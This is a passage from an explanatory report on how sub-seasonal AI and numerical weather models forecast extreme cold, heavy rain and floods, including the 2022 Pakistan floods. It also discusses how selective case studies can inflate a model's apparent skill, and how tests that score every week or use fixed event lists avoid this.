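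#### A false alarm for Warsaw

Magnusson also included a case in which forecasts pointed to a cold spell in Warsaw on 24 to 26 January 2026 that did not arrive. The maps show forecasts made 12, 8 and 5 days ahead, so this too is a medium-range example. It is still useful because most case studies include only events that happened.

As Magnusson explains, calling a forecast a false alarm first requires a threshold for the event, such as the coldest tenth. An ensemble forecast also requires a threshold for the probability that counts as a warning. If the ensemble gives a 30% chance of extreme cold and the cold does not come, the forecast is a false alarm for someone who acts at 25% but not for someone who acts at 40%.

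Errors in timing and location also make cold-spell forecasts harder to score. If a cold spell arrives two days later or a few hundred kilometres further east than predicted, the forecast gets one false alarm and one miss under strict scoring, even though it had much of the weather pattern right. These errors matter less when forecasts are scored on weekly averages over large regions than on daily temperatures in one city.

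An event counts as forecast on Magnusson's maps where the ensemble average passes the 90th percentile of the model's climatology. The equivalent for cold is the coldest tenth. This rule becomes very strict at longer lead times because the ensemble average moves towards normal. If temperatures follow a bell curve and the ensemble is reliable, the correlations for northern Finland imply that the average would reach the coldest tenth in about one in 19 forecasts for week two, but only one in 8,000 for week three. A forecaster using the rule three weeks ahead would have almost no false alarms but would miss almost every cold spell.

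## Heavy rain and floods

Location errors make forecasts of cold spells hard to score, and they are a much bigger problem for heavy rain because a storm can flood one valley and leave the next one dry. Forecasts of heavy rain were also the weakest in the case studies of past extremes described earlier.

### Why rain is harder than temperature

A heat wave can cover half a continent, while the heaviest rain may fall on an area a few tens of kilometres across. The grids of sub-seasonal AI models are too coarse to show such local rain. At 45° latitude, one cell of a 1.5° grid covers nearly 20,000 km². If a storm drops 100 mm on 1,000 km² of the cell and the rest stays dry, the cell's average is only 5 mm.

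Small features also become unpredictable soonest. Dong and Mengaldo (2026) argue in *S2S-JEPA* that AI models get worse beyond two weeks largely because developers train them to predict fine detail that is no longer predictable. They propose forecasting only the slowly varying part of the weather. This might help forecasters estimate the odds of a wet fortnight over a large region, but not predict a single downpour.

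Rain amounts are also very skewed. Temperatures scatter fairly evenly around their average, but rainfall cannot be negative, and a few very wet weeks can account for much of a year's total. If nine of ten ensemble members forecast 10 mm for a week and the tenth forecasts 210 mm, the ensemble average is 30 mm, three times the amount in nine of the ten forecasts.

Bias is harder to correct in a skewed distribution like rainfall's, because a model can have the right average and still produce too much light rain and too little heavy rain. *QuantWeather* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared the rainfall threshold for the wettest fifth of weeks in FuXi-S2S's forecasts with the same threshold in ERA5. In week three, FuXi-S2S's threshold was lower for most places and dates, so comparing its raw forecasts with past weather would underestimate the chance of a wet week.

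### Storms forecast in the wrong place

Suppose 60 mm of rain falls in one grid cell and none in the next. One model forecasts the 60 mm but puts it in the neighbouring cell, and another forecasts no rain at all. The first model's errors total 120 mm and the second's total 60 mm, although the first forecast would have been more useful to a flood forecaster. Meteorologists call this the double penalty because the misplaced storm counts as a miss where the rain fell and as a false alarm where it was forecast. The double penalty favours smooth forecasts, including the blurred ones that some AI models produce.

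One remedy is to score forecasts over a neighbourhood instead of at a single point. Averaged over both cells, the misplaced storm matches the observed 30 mm, while the dry forecast is 30 mm too low. The right neighbourhood size depends on the user, because a 50 km error that matters a great deal for a town may hardly matter for a large river basin.

Loveday and Hertneky (2025) found in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* that the size of the neighbourhood can change which model scores better at lead times of up to 48 hours. They compared GraphCast with HRRR, an American numerical model with a 3 km grid, using 973 forecasts from 2022–2024 and rain gauges across the United States. They scored the forecasts with the threshold-weighted CRPS for six-hour rainfall above the local 99th percentile.

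GraphCast scored better than HRRR at every lead time when the comparison used only the forecast for the grid point at each gauge. When the comparison instead treated all the grid values in an area around the gauge as an ensemble, with areas of about the same size for both models, HRRR scored better at the shortest lead times but not at longer ones. Part of this change may come from the number of values, since HRRR has 63 grid points in an area where GraphCast has one.

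GraphCast also forecast heavy rain much less often than the gauges recorded it. Its coarse grid explains only part of this difference. When Loveday and Hertneky averaged HRRR's rain over an area about the size of a GraphCast cell, HRRR's heaviest amounts decreased but were still well above GraphCast's.

Small errors in timing and location already have little effect on weekly rainfall totals on a 1.5° grid. Three weeks ahead, however, a model may place a whole series of storms several hundred kilometres from where they occur. Scoring the forecast over a neighbourhood of any reasonable size cannot compensate for an error that large.

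### How far ahead ECMWF's model can forecast extreme rain in Europe

In Europe, forecasts of extreme rain on a particular day lose their skill well short of three weeks ahead. Rivoire, Martius and colleagues, in *Assessment of S2S ensemble extreme precipitation forecast skill over Europe*, scored 2,080 of ECMWF's reforecasts, covering 2001–2020. On a 0.5° grid, they counted a day as extreme if its rainfall was in the top 5% for the season.

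Their main score counts an ensemble as forecasting extreme rain if at least 6 of its 11 members show it. The score is the number of days on which the forecast was wrong, divided by the number on which extreme rain was forecast or occurred. A perfect forecast scores 0, and one with no hits scores 1. Days on which extreme rain was neither forecast nor observed are left out, so correct forecasts for the many ordinary days do not improve the score.

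The table shows how far ahead the forecasts were better than chance.

| What the forecast had to get right | November to April | May to October |
|---|---|---|
| The day and the grid cell | more than 7 days in many regions, 11 at best | less than 6 days in most places |
| The day, anywhere in a box of about 150 km | up to 11 days in many regions | 8 to 11 days in Italy and on some western coasts |
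| The week, in the right grid cell | into days 8–14 in most places | less skill than in winter |

Rivoire and colleagues attribute the difference between the seasons to the type of rain. In winter, most European rain comes from large weather systems, while in summer much of it comes from small thunderstorms. The forecasts were best in Norway, Portugal and the area south of the Alps. Mountains may help because they partly determine where the rain falls.

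Being better than chance is a low standard. A forecast with a score of 0.8 can be better than chance, but if misses and false alarms are equally common, it has two misses and two false alarms for every hit, so it catches only a third of the extremes.

However, the yes-or-no rule ignores any probability below about 50%. Three weeks ahead, a rise in the chance of extreme rain from 5% to 15% would be useful to know about, but the rule would still count it as a "no". Rivoire and colleagues also calculated the Brier skill score, which uses the probabilities, and found even shorter limits. A small ensemble lowers this score, and they did not correct for that. ECMWF's full ensemble might therefore show some skill for longer, but these results give little reason to expect useful local warnings in week three.

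### The 2022 floods in Pakistan

The best-known claim that an AI model can predict heavy rain weeks ahead concerns the summer 2022 floods in Pakistan. Repeated surges of monsoon rain from early July to late August killed 1,730 people and left more than 2.1 million homeless. The developers of FuXi-S2S used the floods to illustrate their model, which was trained only on data up to 2016.

Observed rain from 16 to 31 August, the wettest part of the season, was about six standard deviations above normal when averaged over a box from 60° to 70° east and 25° to 35° north. The box measures about 1,100 by 960 km and includes much of southern Afghanistan and the south and west of Pakistan. The observations came from a dataset based on satellites and gauges, not from ERA5.

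The comparison used seven start dates between 21 July and 11 August, 26 to 5 days before the period began. ECMWF's real-time ensemble and FuXi-S2S each had 51 members, so the unequal ensemble sizes in the developers' main tests do not affect this comparison.

| Start date | FuXi-S2S | ECMWF |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July (26 days ahead) | at least 4 standard deviations above normal | about a third of the observed anomaly, or roughly 2 standard deviations |
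| 28 July (19 days ahead) | stronger than on 21 July, with a wide spread | still too weak |
| Later dates | varied from one start to the next | gradually approached the observed amount |

FuXi-S2S therefore predicted extreme rain at least four days earlier than ECMWF, since the next start date after 21 July was 25 July. The comparison included no earlier start dates, so it does not show when either model first gave a signal. Both models' 21 July forecasts pointed to a much wetter period than normal, but FuXi-S2S predicted more rain.

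FuXi-S2S's forecast was also surprisingly strong given the model's limited skill at this range. Globally, both models' forecasts of rain had a correlation below 0.5 with the outcomes. Even with a correlation of 0.5, a reliable ensemble average should vary only half as much as the weather itself, so an average four standard deviations above normal would be eight times the usual size of the model's forecast anomalies. Very large anomalies are more likely for rain than for temperature, because rain does not follow a bell curve. But the forecast still implies either an exceptionally strong signal or some exaggeration, and a single flood is not enough evidence to tell which.

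To find the source of the signal, the developers calculated how small changes in sea surface temperature would affect the forecast rain. The forecasts from 21 and 28 July both responded to temperatures in the tropical Pacific and the western Indian Ocean. This fits earlier research that linked the floods to a developing La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, and to a similar temperature pattern in the Indian Ocean. The agreement makes it more plausible that the forecast was a real success, but it does not explain why ECMWF's model, which also includes the ocean, predicted less rain.

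The developers chose this event after it had happened, and one of the paper's reviewers objected to how it used such cases. The best check would be to count how often, in other summers, FuXi-S2S forecast this much rain and no flood followed.

#### The same floods one to ten days ahead

Almeida and colleagues later studied the same floods, but only at lead times of one to ten days. They compared the noise-based ensembles described earlier, built from GraphCast, SFNO and FuXi, with the IFS ensemble and ECMWF's medium-range AI ensemble.

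Each ensemble was scored on how well it distinguished rain in the top 1% from other rain, for each day of August 2022 and each cell of a 1° grid over Pakistan. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing. One day ahead, the best GraphCast ensemble scored about 0.86. With one type of noise, GraphCast stayed above 0.6 until day seven, while FuXi fell from 0.83 to 0.32 over the range of lead times. SFNO stayed below 0.44. Its rainfall is calculated by a separate network, which was trained on ERA5 instead of on SFNO's own forecasts.

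ECMWF's AI ensemble was significantly better than the IFS ensemble up to five days ahead. The study therefore supports using a purpose-built AI ensemble for short-range forecasts of this flood, but it doesn't show that every AI model would be adequate. The AI models also did better on a heat wave in China in the same month, and their scores for heat fell more slowly with lead time.

This score measures only how well a forecast ranks the risk. A model that always predicts too little rain can still score well if it predicts the most rain where the most falls. Almeida and colleagues also warn that ERA5, which they use as the reference, is less reliable for rain in the tropics and in places with sparse observations. They put the Pakistan floods in both categories.

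FuXi and its sub-seasonal relative are different models, and they were used for very different tasks. FuXi had very little skill ten days ahead at predicting extreme rain on a particular day in a particular cell. The sub-seasonal model gave a strong signal 26 days ahead, but for average rainfall over 16 days and an area about the size of Egypt. Its forecast could have given early notice of a very wet end to August, but not of which districts would flood or when. Earlier heat waves also contributed to the disaster by increasing snowmelt.

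### A test on more than 2,400 floods

Guan and colleagues tested PBC, their machine-learning correction of ECMWF's forecasts, on many floods rather than one famous one. They used the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), an international catalogue that lists a central point, start date and alert level for each flood. They collected every flood from January 2016 to May 2026 and kept those whose start date matched the first day of a weekly forecast. That left 2,435 floods for forecasts of days 19 to 25 and 2,428 for days 26 to 32.

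For each flood, they scored the forecast probability that the seven days from its start date would be among the wettest 5% of weeks. They scored the land cells in a box extending 10° in each direction from the flood's centre. The severe floods in the table are those that killed more than 100 people or displaced more than 80,000.

| Brier skill score | Raw ECMWF | Debiased ECMWF | With PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
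| All floods | 0.04–0.06 | near zero | about 0.07–0.12 |
| 88 severe floods | 0.04–0.07 | no better than raw | about 0.07–0.18 |

Guan and colleagues report that PBC improved scores by 76–92% for all floods and 86–150% for severe ones. The last column applies those percentages to the rounded raw scores. Its ranges are wide because either percentage could apply to either end of the raw range. For all floods, PBC added about 0.03 to 0.06 to the raw score.

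PBC therefore nearly doubled the skill, but the skill was very small to begin with. Even at the upper end for all floods, the average squared error was only about 12% lower than that of climatology. For comparison, a reliable forecast with a skill score of 0.10 over all weeks might give a 26% chance of extreme rain on one date in ten and just under 3% on the others. About three out of four of the 26% warnings would be false alarms.

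#### What the flood test measures

The box around each flood is 20° across, or about 2,200 km near the equator, so most of its cells may be far from the flood. A forecast can therefore score well if it is informative about very wet weeks somewhere in the region, even if it puts the rain over the wrong river. The seven-day period can also miss rain that fell before the flood's recorded start, which matters most for large rivers that rise slowly.

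Testing only periods when a flood occurred favours forecasts that are too wet. If 12% of the cells in these boxes had rain in the wettest 5% of weeks, a forecast that gave every cell a 12% chance would have a skill score of 0.04. That is about the same as the lower scores for raw ECMWF, although such a forecast would not distinguish wet places or weeks from dry ones. Some of the raw model's apparent skill may therefore come from forecasting heavy rain too often, an advantage that debiasing would remove.

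Sampling noise is unlikely to explain why debiasing did so badly, because the researchers set each debiased threshold using 1,980 reforecast values (nine dates, 20 years and 11 members). *FengWu-W2S* (2024) describes a similar pattern in an AI model, whose rain forecasts outside the tropics correlated better with the outcomes when measured as departures from the observed climatology instead of the model's own. Debiasing, the usual correction, may therefore be less suitable for rain than for temperature, whatever type of model produced the forecast.

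PBC is less likely to have done well just by exaggerating the probability of extreme rain. It was trained on all weeks, with or without floods, so exaggerating would have raised its training error. In a separate test on all weeks of 2016–2024, PBC improved the debiased ECMWF forecasts of extreme rain in 96% of grid cells at both lead times. Raw ECMWF forecasts had little or no skill in that test, but PBC did better than climatology.

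The evidence is also weaker than the number of floods makes it look, because Guan and colleagues treated each flood as a separate case when they tested for significance. Two floods in neighbouring countries in the same week have overlapping boxes, so the test counts many of the same cells twice. For most of their other results, they allowed for links between nearby dates. The double counting matters most for the 88 severe floods, because several could belong to one monsoon season.

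The results also depend more on recent years, because until July 2023 only floods that began on a Monday or Friday could match a forecast. After that, floods that began on any day could. If floods were spread evenly over time, more than half of the cases would come from the last three years of the period.

The test supports using machine learning to correct the numerical model's rain forecasts. It did not include any stand-alone AI model, so it does not show how well FuXi-S2S or AIFS-SUBS would have forecast the same floods. In ECMWF's real-time competition, PBC's rain forecasts also scored higher than those of the numerical and AI models.

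### Predicting the odds of a wet week directly

Some of the developers of FuXi-S2S have since tried to avoid debiasing. QuantWeather, built by Chen, Su and colleagues, still steps the forecast forward one day at a time, but a second output gives the probability that rainfall will be in each fifth of its climatological distribution. The model learns these probabilities from past weather during training, so it does not need a large set of reforecasts to correct them.

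QuantWeather was tested on 104 start dates in 2022 against 51-member ensembles from ECMWF and FuXi-S2S. Rain counted as extreme if it was in the wettest fifth, which normally happens one week in five, so the test is weak evidence of how well the models forecast rain heavy enough to cause floods. QuantWeather scored better than both ensembles, globally and over land, in each of weeks three to six. The table gives its Brier skill scores for the wettest fifth.

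| Area | Days 15–21 | Days 36–42 |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 0.101 | 0.094 |
| Sea | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| Globe | 0.046 | 0.042 |

The scores hardly fall with lead time. Most of the information in the starting weather should be lost between week three and week six, so the skill probably comes mainly from slower influences. These could include the La Niña during the test year, or long-term changes that have made wet weeks more or less common in some places than in the climatology. One test year is not enough to tell these apart.

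Dry regions may also raise the land score. The researchers excluded only places where the threshold for the wettest fifth was 0.005 mm or less, so in some deserts a trace of rain could count as extreme.

Ensemble size also affects this comparison. Estimating probabilities by counting the members of a 51-member ensemble lowers a skill score by about 0.02 even if the model is reliable, and QuantWeather's global RPSS was only 0.030 to 0.033. QuantWeather largely avoids this penalty because it produces probabilities directly, and it did nearly as well with one member as with 32. Its reported scores came from eight members. When the researchers cut the ECMWF and FuXi-S2S ensembles to eight members, both systems' scores became mostly negative. This is expected even for forecasts with some real skill, because counting only eight members lowers the score by about 0.12. Fair scores for the two ensembles,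 which correct for ensemble size, would show how much of QuantWeather's advantage comes from better forecasts of rain.

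## The charge of cherry-picking

An anonymous reviewer of the FuXi-S2S paper for *Nature Communications* suspected that the model's developers had chosen examples to make it look better than it was. The journal published the reviews and the developers' replies in a *Peer Review File*.

### The peer review of FuXi-S2S

Reviewer 2 recommended publication, subject to two main criticisms. The first was that the paper had no significance tests, although some of the improvements were marginal. The second was that its language was "slightly sensationalist", and here the reviewer also had the impression that the case studies and examples were "cherry-picked to some extent to show off FuXi to the best advantage".

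The reviewer did not say which cases they meant. The Pakistan floods were the paper's only extreme weather event, but the published version also plots four MJO forecasts, started between June 2018 and March 2021. Elsewhere, the reviewer cited the Pakistan case as a sign of good performance and praised the analysis of what led to the floods, so the remark was probably a complaint about presentation, not a rejection of that case.

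Most of Reviewer 2's requested changes concern one-sided descriptions of average scores. For the 500 hPa circulation, the developers had called FuXi-S2S "superior" at some lead times and "marginally inferior" at others, although the differences were about the same size. They had also written that its probability scores were consistently higher than ECMWF's for every variable. The reviewer replied that "this is not true", since ECMWF's model was better for single weeks of tropical rain.

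| Objection | What the developers did |
|---|---|
| No significance tests (Reviewer 2) | Added tests to the charts and maps of skill scores |
| Cases seemed cherry-picked (Reviewer 2) | Toned down the language, but added no cases and did not explain how they had chosen the existing ones |
| FuXi-S2S's flood forecasts jumped from one start date to the next, while ECMWF's moved steadily towards the observed rain (Reviewer 2) | Added the range of the middle half of each ensemble to the figure, and suggested that the influence of sea surface temperature changes with lead time |
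| The floods showed "remarkable utility", although this was "just one case study" (Reviewer 3) | Deleted "remarkable" |
| FuXi-S2S "comprehensively surpasses" ECMWF's model (Reviewer 3) | Deleted "comprehensively" and limited the claim to the variables tested |

In significance tests, the FuXi-S2S ensemble average followed observed variations in rain and outgoing heat radiation significantly better than that of ECMWF's model, but it was not significantly better for temperature or the 500 hPa circulation. In the paper's abstract, the developers now claim an advantage only for rain and radiation. The tests use averages over many dates, so they cannot show whether one successful flood forecast was due to skill or luck.

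Reviewer 3's questions also led the developers to add results less favourable to FuXi-S2S. When the forecasts were scored against a rainfall dataset other than ERA5, FuXi-S2S was still ahead at most lead times, but ECMWF's model had the better RPSS in week three. Both models had too little spread, and for rain the shortfall was larger in FuXi-S2S. Individual FuXi-S2S members also lost fine detail as lead time increased, which ECMWF's members did not. All three reviewers were satisfied with the revised paper.

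### How selection can produce a winning record

Suppose two forecasting systems are equally good, and researchers compare them on 20 extreme events. Each system will win about 10. The developers of either one could publish three of its wins as case studies, and every figure would be accurate.

Even a much worse system could do this. The table assumes that the events are independent.

| Share of events that the system wins | Expected wins in 20 events | Chance of at least three wins to show | Chance of winning three events named in advance |
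|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | over 99.9% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 6 | 96% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 4 | 79% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2 | 32% | 0.1% |

Three wins are therefore fairly good evidence if someone named the events beforehand, and almost none if the developers could choose from 20.

Requiring the wins to be clear does not help much. If two equally good systems each have a 25% chance of clearly winning any given event, each still has a 91% chance of at least three clear wins. Selecting events also exaggerates the advantage. Suppose the difference between the two systems' errors averages zero but varies from event to event with a standard deviation of 1 °C. In the three events that favour one system most, its average lead will be about 1.5 °C.

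Researchers can also choose which start date to show for a single event. If two systems are evenly matched and there are six independent start dates, the chance that a given system produces the better forecast from at least one of them is 1 − (1/2)⁶, or 98%. The chance that each system does so at least once is 97%, so both groups of developers could publish a figure of the same event with their own system ahead.

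Forecasts started a few days apart are not independent, because they begin from similar weather. If six start dates carry only as much information as three independent ones, the chance of at least one win falls to 88%. For the Pakistan floods, the FuXi-S2S paper plots the average rainfall forecast from all seven start dates examined, so readers can see how much the forecasts changed, but it shows maps for only two of them.

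Choosing events because one system forecast them well favours that system, even if it never exaggerates. A researcher can select events this way without meaning to mislead, for example by plotting several and keeping the clearest figure. This selection problem differs from the forecaster's dilemma, which favours models that exaggerate, no matter who chooses the events.

### Other choices that affect the result

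Researchers choose more than the event and the start date. Biegert and colleagues list seven decisions in any comparison of AI and numerical models, such as the region, the weather variable and the scoring method. Even two options for each give 128 possible comparisons. A case study involves more choices, such as the lead time and whether to show the ensemble average or the best member.

The winter storm that froze Texas in February 2021 shows how much such choices matter. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review of 73 peer-reviewed papers, describes two studies of the storm. In one, the AI model Aurora matched the American numerical model one day ahead but did worse than it seven days ahead. In the other, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast were better than ECMWF's high-resolution model at several lead times. The studies compared different models,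 so they do not contradict each other, but someone who read only one could get the wrong idea of how AI models in general handled the storm.

The review attributes much of the disagreement about AI and extreme weather to case selection and the choice of scores and reference data. It also notes that developers wrote many of the studies of newer AI ensembles, and that independent evaluations are largely lacking. According to a study it cites on the conditions that produce severe thunderstorms, single cases can easily lead to different conclusions from a larger sample.

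Guan and colleagues make a related criticism of research on the practical value of sub-seasonal forecasts. They write that the evidence often consists of "isolated case studies" that use custom corrections to extract a signal from the raw forecasts. A correction designed for one case may not work elsewhere.

These are criticisms of common practice. Unlike Reviewer 2, none of these researchers suggests that a particular group picked cases to flatter its model.

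### The six cases for TianXing-S2S

Mu and colleagues present six extreme weeks in East Asia to illustrate what TianXing-S2S can do four weeks ahead.

| Type | Dates | Where the case appears |
|---|---|---|
| Heat (Sichuan Basin) | 29 August – 4 September 2018 | main paper |
| Heat (southeastern China) | 5–11 July 2021 | supplement |
| Cold | 3–9 December 2018 | supplement |
| Cold | 18–24 October 2021 | supplement |
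| Rain (North China) | 11–17 July 2018 | main paper |
| Rain | 9–15 May 2021 | supplement |

They write that they selected these events "as examples" for a qualitative evaluation. They do not say what made an event eligible, how many others they considered, or whether they chose the six before seeing the forecasts. For each event they show forecasts from a single start date, so readers cannot see whether a forecast started a few days earlier or later would have given the same result.

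Mu and colleagues found that TianXing-S2S did best in both cases in the main paper. For the Sichuan heat wave, its ensemble average had the smallest error, while FuXi-S2S predicted part of the warmth but put its centre in the wrong place, and ECMWF's model gave no meaningful signal. For the July 2018 rain, all three models predicted the dry area around the Yangtze to some extent, but only TianXing-S2S also predicted the wet areas to the north and south of it.

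#### Do the scores over all dates agree?

The six cases are not the only evidence that TianXing-S2S is better, because it also scored well across 2018–2021. Beyond ten days, it had the best global Brier skill scores of the three models for both extreme heat and extreme rain. For the hottest 1% of days, its score stayed positive, while the other two models' scores fell below zero. It outperformed ECMWF's model on extreme heat and rain over nearly all land areas, with exceptions for rain in parts of North Africa.

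The comparison with FuXi-S2S is more convincing than the one with ECMWF, because the small ensemble in ECMWF's reforecasts lowers their scores. A negative score therefore does not show that ECMWF's forecasts of extremes were worse than climatology.

Mu and colleagues scored only the top 5% and top 1% of temperature and rain, so their scores do not cover cold spells. In their discussion, they still list cold spells among the events that TianXing-S2S predicts with superior skill, citing only the two cases in the supplement. They could have tested this directly by calculating a Brier skill score for the coldest 5% of days from forecasts they already had.

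A model with a better average score can still be less accurate in many individual weeks. Suppose one model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.3 with the outcomes and another's have a correlation of 0.2, a large difference at this lead time. If temperatures follow a bell curve and both models are well calibrated, the better model will be closer to the outcome in only 52–54% of all weeks. For weeks two standard deviations above normal, that rises to 61–68%, depending on how much the two models' signals overlap. In six such weeks chosen without regard to the forecasts, the weaker model would be closer in about two on average, and the better model would be closer in all six only 5–10% of the time.

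Mu and colleagues do not discuss any event for which TianXing-S2S did worse than the other models. They may have chosen the most severe events and been lucky, so this is not evidence that they chose events based on the results. But without a selection rule, the cases add little evidence beyond the scores, and they probably make the model's advantage look more consistent than it is.

### A forecast made before the event

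The December 2025 cold outbreak in the eastern United States is stronger evidence than a case reconstructed years later, because Guan and colleagues submitted their forecast before the event. As evidence that the forecast was shared in real time, they cite a news report of 1 December, two weeks before the target week began.

They still chose this case for their paper afterwards. The first two seasons of the competition lasted 26 weeks in total, with forecasts of three variables at two lead times each week. That makes 156 global maps, each with many regions where an unusual week could have matched the forecast.

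A forecaster with no skill could find a success among so many forecasts. Suppose the forecaster warns on five separate occasions that a region will have a week in the coldest fifth. Each warning has a 20% chance of coming true by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 67%. If skill doubles each warning's chance to 40%, the chance of at least one success rises to 92%. One successful warning is therefore only weak evidence of skill unless we know how many similar warnings failed.

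A researcher could test this charge by setting a threshold, such as a 40% chance of temperatures in the coldest fifth over an area of a given size, then finding every forecast in the competition that passed it and counting how many came true. The results would include the December forecast and any similar forecasts that failed.

Guan and colleagues base their main argument on scores over many weeks and floods, not on this outbreak. They describe the outbreak as showing the method's "potential" for early detection of extremes. That is a reasonable use of an example, though readers may remember the map of the outbreak better than the scores.

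### Why meteorologists use case studies

Case studies are standard in meteorology, and it would be unfair to object to them only when AI developers use them. Researchers who work with numerical models also choose famous events. The sixteen sub-seasonal cases described earlier were all events selected for their severity and impact. ECMWF examines individual heat waves and cold spells to find faults in its own models, and has published false alarms as well as successes.

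Case studies also matter to forecast users. An emergency manager, for example, may want to know whether a model would have given enough warning of a past disaster, which a global average cannot show. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) argues that case studies are necessary for public trust in AI models and can reveal rare systematic errors that summary scores hide.

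That study covers three events and had mixed results, as summarised in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. In the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave, ECMWF's high-resolution model had smaller errors than the AI models at short lead times, unlike in ordinary summers. But the AI models better predicted the sharp temperature drop after the peak. For a humid 2023 heat wave in South Asia, the researchers could not make a full comparison because none of the AI models predicted surface humidity. A table of average temperature errors would not have shown that gap, which matters because humidity largely determines how dangerous heat is.

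A case can also suggest why a model succeeds or fails. The same review describes a cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022 and lowered the temperature by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and position better than operational numerical models, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models did not reproduce how abruptly the temperature changed across the front. The researchers who studied it speculate that the AI models had learned how fast such fronts usually move, which would explain the good timing and perhaps also why they did not reproduce this front's unusually abrupt temperature change.

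*Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a framework for testing forecasts of high-impact weather, lets users score a model on all events of one type, narrow the test to a region or period, and then examine a single event to find out why the forecast went wrong. Because they start with the full set, users can tell whether that event is typical of the model's performance.

The review also includes a sub-seasonal example, Zhu and Dai's study of cold events in Eurasia. They found that FuXi-S2S gave skilful forecasts three to four weeks ahead, further ahead than numerical systems did. It was less skilful when the cold came from an unusual circulation pattern with few similar examples in the training data. Including the weaker forecast made the study more useful because it suggests when forecasters should trust the model less, which other researchers can test on more winters.

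## Tests that count every event or are fixed in advance

Even case studies that include weaker forecasts, like Zhu and Dai's, depend on which cases the researchers choose. Researchers can avoid choosing cases by scoring every week over several years, using a published list of events, or submitting forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

### Scoring every week

Guan and colleagues scored 939 forecasts of extreme weeks, two a week from 2016 to 2024. Each forecast gave the probability that days 19 to 25 would fall in the top or bottom 5% of the local climatology. The test includes weeks when nothing unusual happened, so it counts false alarms. At a single place, the nine years contain about 470 separate weeks, of which about 23 should be in the hottest 5%.

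The table gives global Brier skill scores (BSS) for ECMWF's numerical forecasts with and without PBC, the machine-learning correction described earlier.

| Weeks to forecast | ECMWF | ECMWF with PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest 5% | 0.07 after debiasing | about 0.11 |
| Highest 5% for air pressure | 0.05 after debiasing | about 0.07 |
| Wettest 5% | little or no skill, raw or debiased | better than climatology |
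| Lowest 5% for each variable, including cold | little or no skill, raw or debiased | better than climatology |

PBC improved on debiased forecasts in 85% of grid cells for temperature and 89% for pressure, and the gains were similar at days 26 to 32. The improvement is widespread but small. If a reliable forecast gave a raised chance of extreme heat on one date in ten and the same low chance on all the others, the raised chance would be about 22% with a BSS of 0.07 and about 26% with PBC's score.

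Some of this gain may come from reducing random noise. ECMWF's ensemble had 51 members for most of the period, which lowers its score by nearly 0.02 compared with an unlimited ensemble. PBC reduces the effect of that noise by blending with climatology, which could explain up to half of the gain for extreme heat. Users still benefit, since they would otherwise receive the noisy forecast, but this part of the gain would not come from new information about the coming weather.

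Warming also affects the scores for heat, because Guan and colleagues took the thresholds from the previous 20 years. If weeks above the threshold now occur 10% of the time at some place, always forecasting 10% gives a BSS of 0.03 there. If they occur 15% of the time, always forecasting 15% gives 0.07, as much as the debiased ECMWF forecasts scored on average. A long El Niño can also raise scores in the tropics by keeping temperatures high for months. Measuring the scores against a climatology adjusted for the trend would show how much skill remains.

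The test includes no stand-alone AI model. Guan and colleagues compared PBC with FuXi-S2S, but only on quintile forecasts. The nearest equivalent for a stand-alone model is the test of TianXing-S2S on all dates, which used unequal ensembles.

Developers can also keep adjusting a method until it does well in tests on past years, because they know how those years turned out. They can do this even if they train each version only on earlier data.

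### A published list of events

*Extreme Weather Bench* gives every developer the same list of events from 2020–2024: heat waves, major freezes, outbreaks of severe thunderstorms, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that often bring heavy rain). A developer who uses the full list cannot leave out the events that a model forecast badly.

The list still depends on which events people noticed. Its compilers started from reports by the World Meteorological Organization, US disaster databases, ECMWF's catalogue of severe events, news stories, Wikipedia and suggestions from colleagues. They acknowledge that no comprehensive free archive exists outside the United States, so the list probably misses events in countries with less news coverage.

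The compilers then set the boundaries of each heat wave by fixed rules. Temperatures had to stay above the 85th percentile of the 1990–2019 climatology for at least three days, with short gaps allowed. Starting from a central point such as Seattle, the compilers widened a box one degree at a time until fewer than half of the points along each edge met the condition. For a freeze, temperatures had to stay below both 0 °C and the 15th percentile. These rules prevent a researcher from choosing dates or a region that suit a particular model.

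#### How far it counts false alarms

Testing only on events that happened would reward exaggerated forecasts, so the compilers added ordinary periods for comparison. For temperature, they automatically identified periods when a large region stayed between the 16th and 84th percentiles for at least five days, then drew a random sample. For thunderstorms, they used days with no tornado reports and fewer than ten hail reports in the United States and Canada.

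A model that adds 3 °C to every forecast would do badly on the ordinary periods. A model that exaggerates only occasionally is harder to detect, because a few false heat waves may hardly change its average error. Both groups can also omit weather that was warm but fell just short of a heat wave, which is where many false alarms would occur. The compilers calculate a false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that were wrong, only for severe thunderstorms. They provide no ordinary periods for tropical cyclones or atmospheric rivers.

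Their results resemble those for record-breaking weather. During periods of ordinary temperatures, all the AI models had smaller errors than ECMWF's high-resolution numerical model. For the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave, only AIFS predicted the peak temperature better than the numerical model at every lead time, and no AI model did better than the numerical model on the warmest night. For thunderstorms, the AI models had fewer false alarms than the numerical model on outbreak days but overpredicted the risk on quiet days.

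#### Why it does not yet apply to weeks three to six

The published comparisons use single forecasts from medium-range models, and their examples extend up to ten days ahead. The developers plan to add ensembles and say that others could use the list for sub-seasonal forecasts. The list has no category for floods, and atmospheric rivers are scored on the moisture they carry rather than the rain that falls.

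The compilers chose 2020–2024 because many AI models did not train on those years. AIFS-SUBS did train on them, so ECMWF would have to retrain it to test it fairly on these events. FuXi-S2S trained only on data up to 2016, so it would not need retraining. But many three-day heat waves would not stand out in weekly averages.

### A competition in real time

Since August 2025, teams in ECMWF's AI Weather Quest have submitted global forecasts every week for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32, so they can't benefit from knowing the outcome. The forecasts give the probability that temperature, rain and air pressure will fall in each fifth of their climatological distributions. ECMWF scores all the forecasts with the ranked probability skill score (RPSS) and publishes the results weekly. A season lasts 13 weeks, and each team can enter up to three models.

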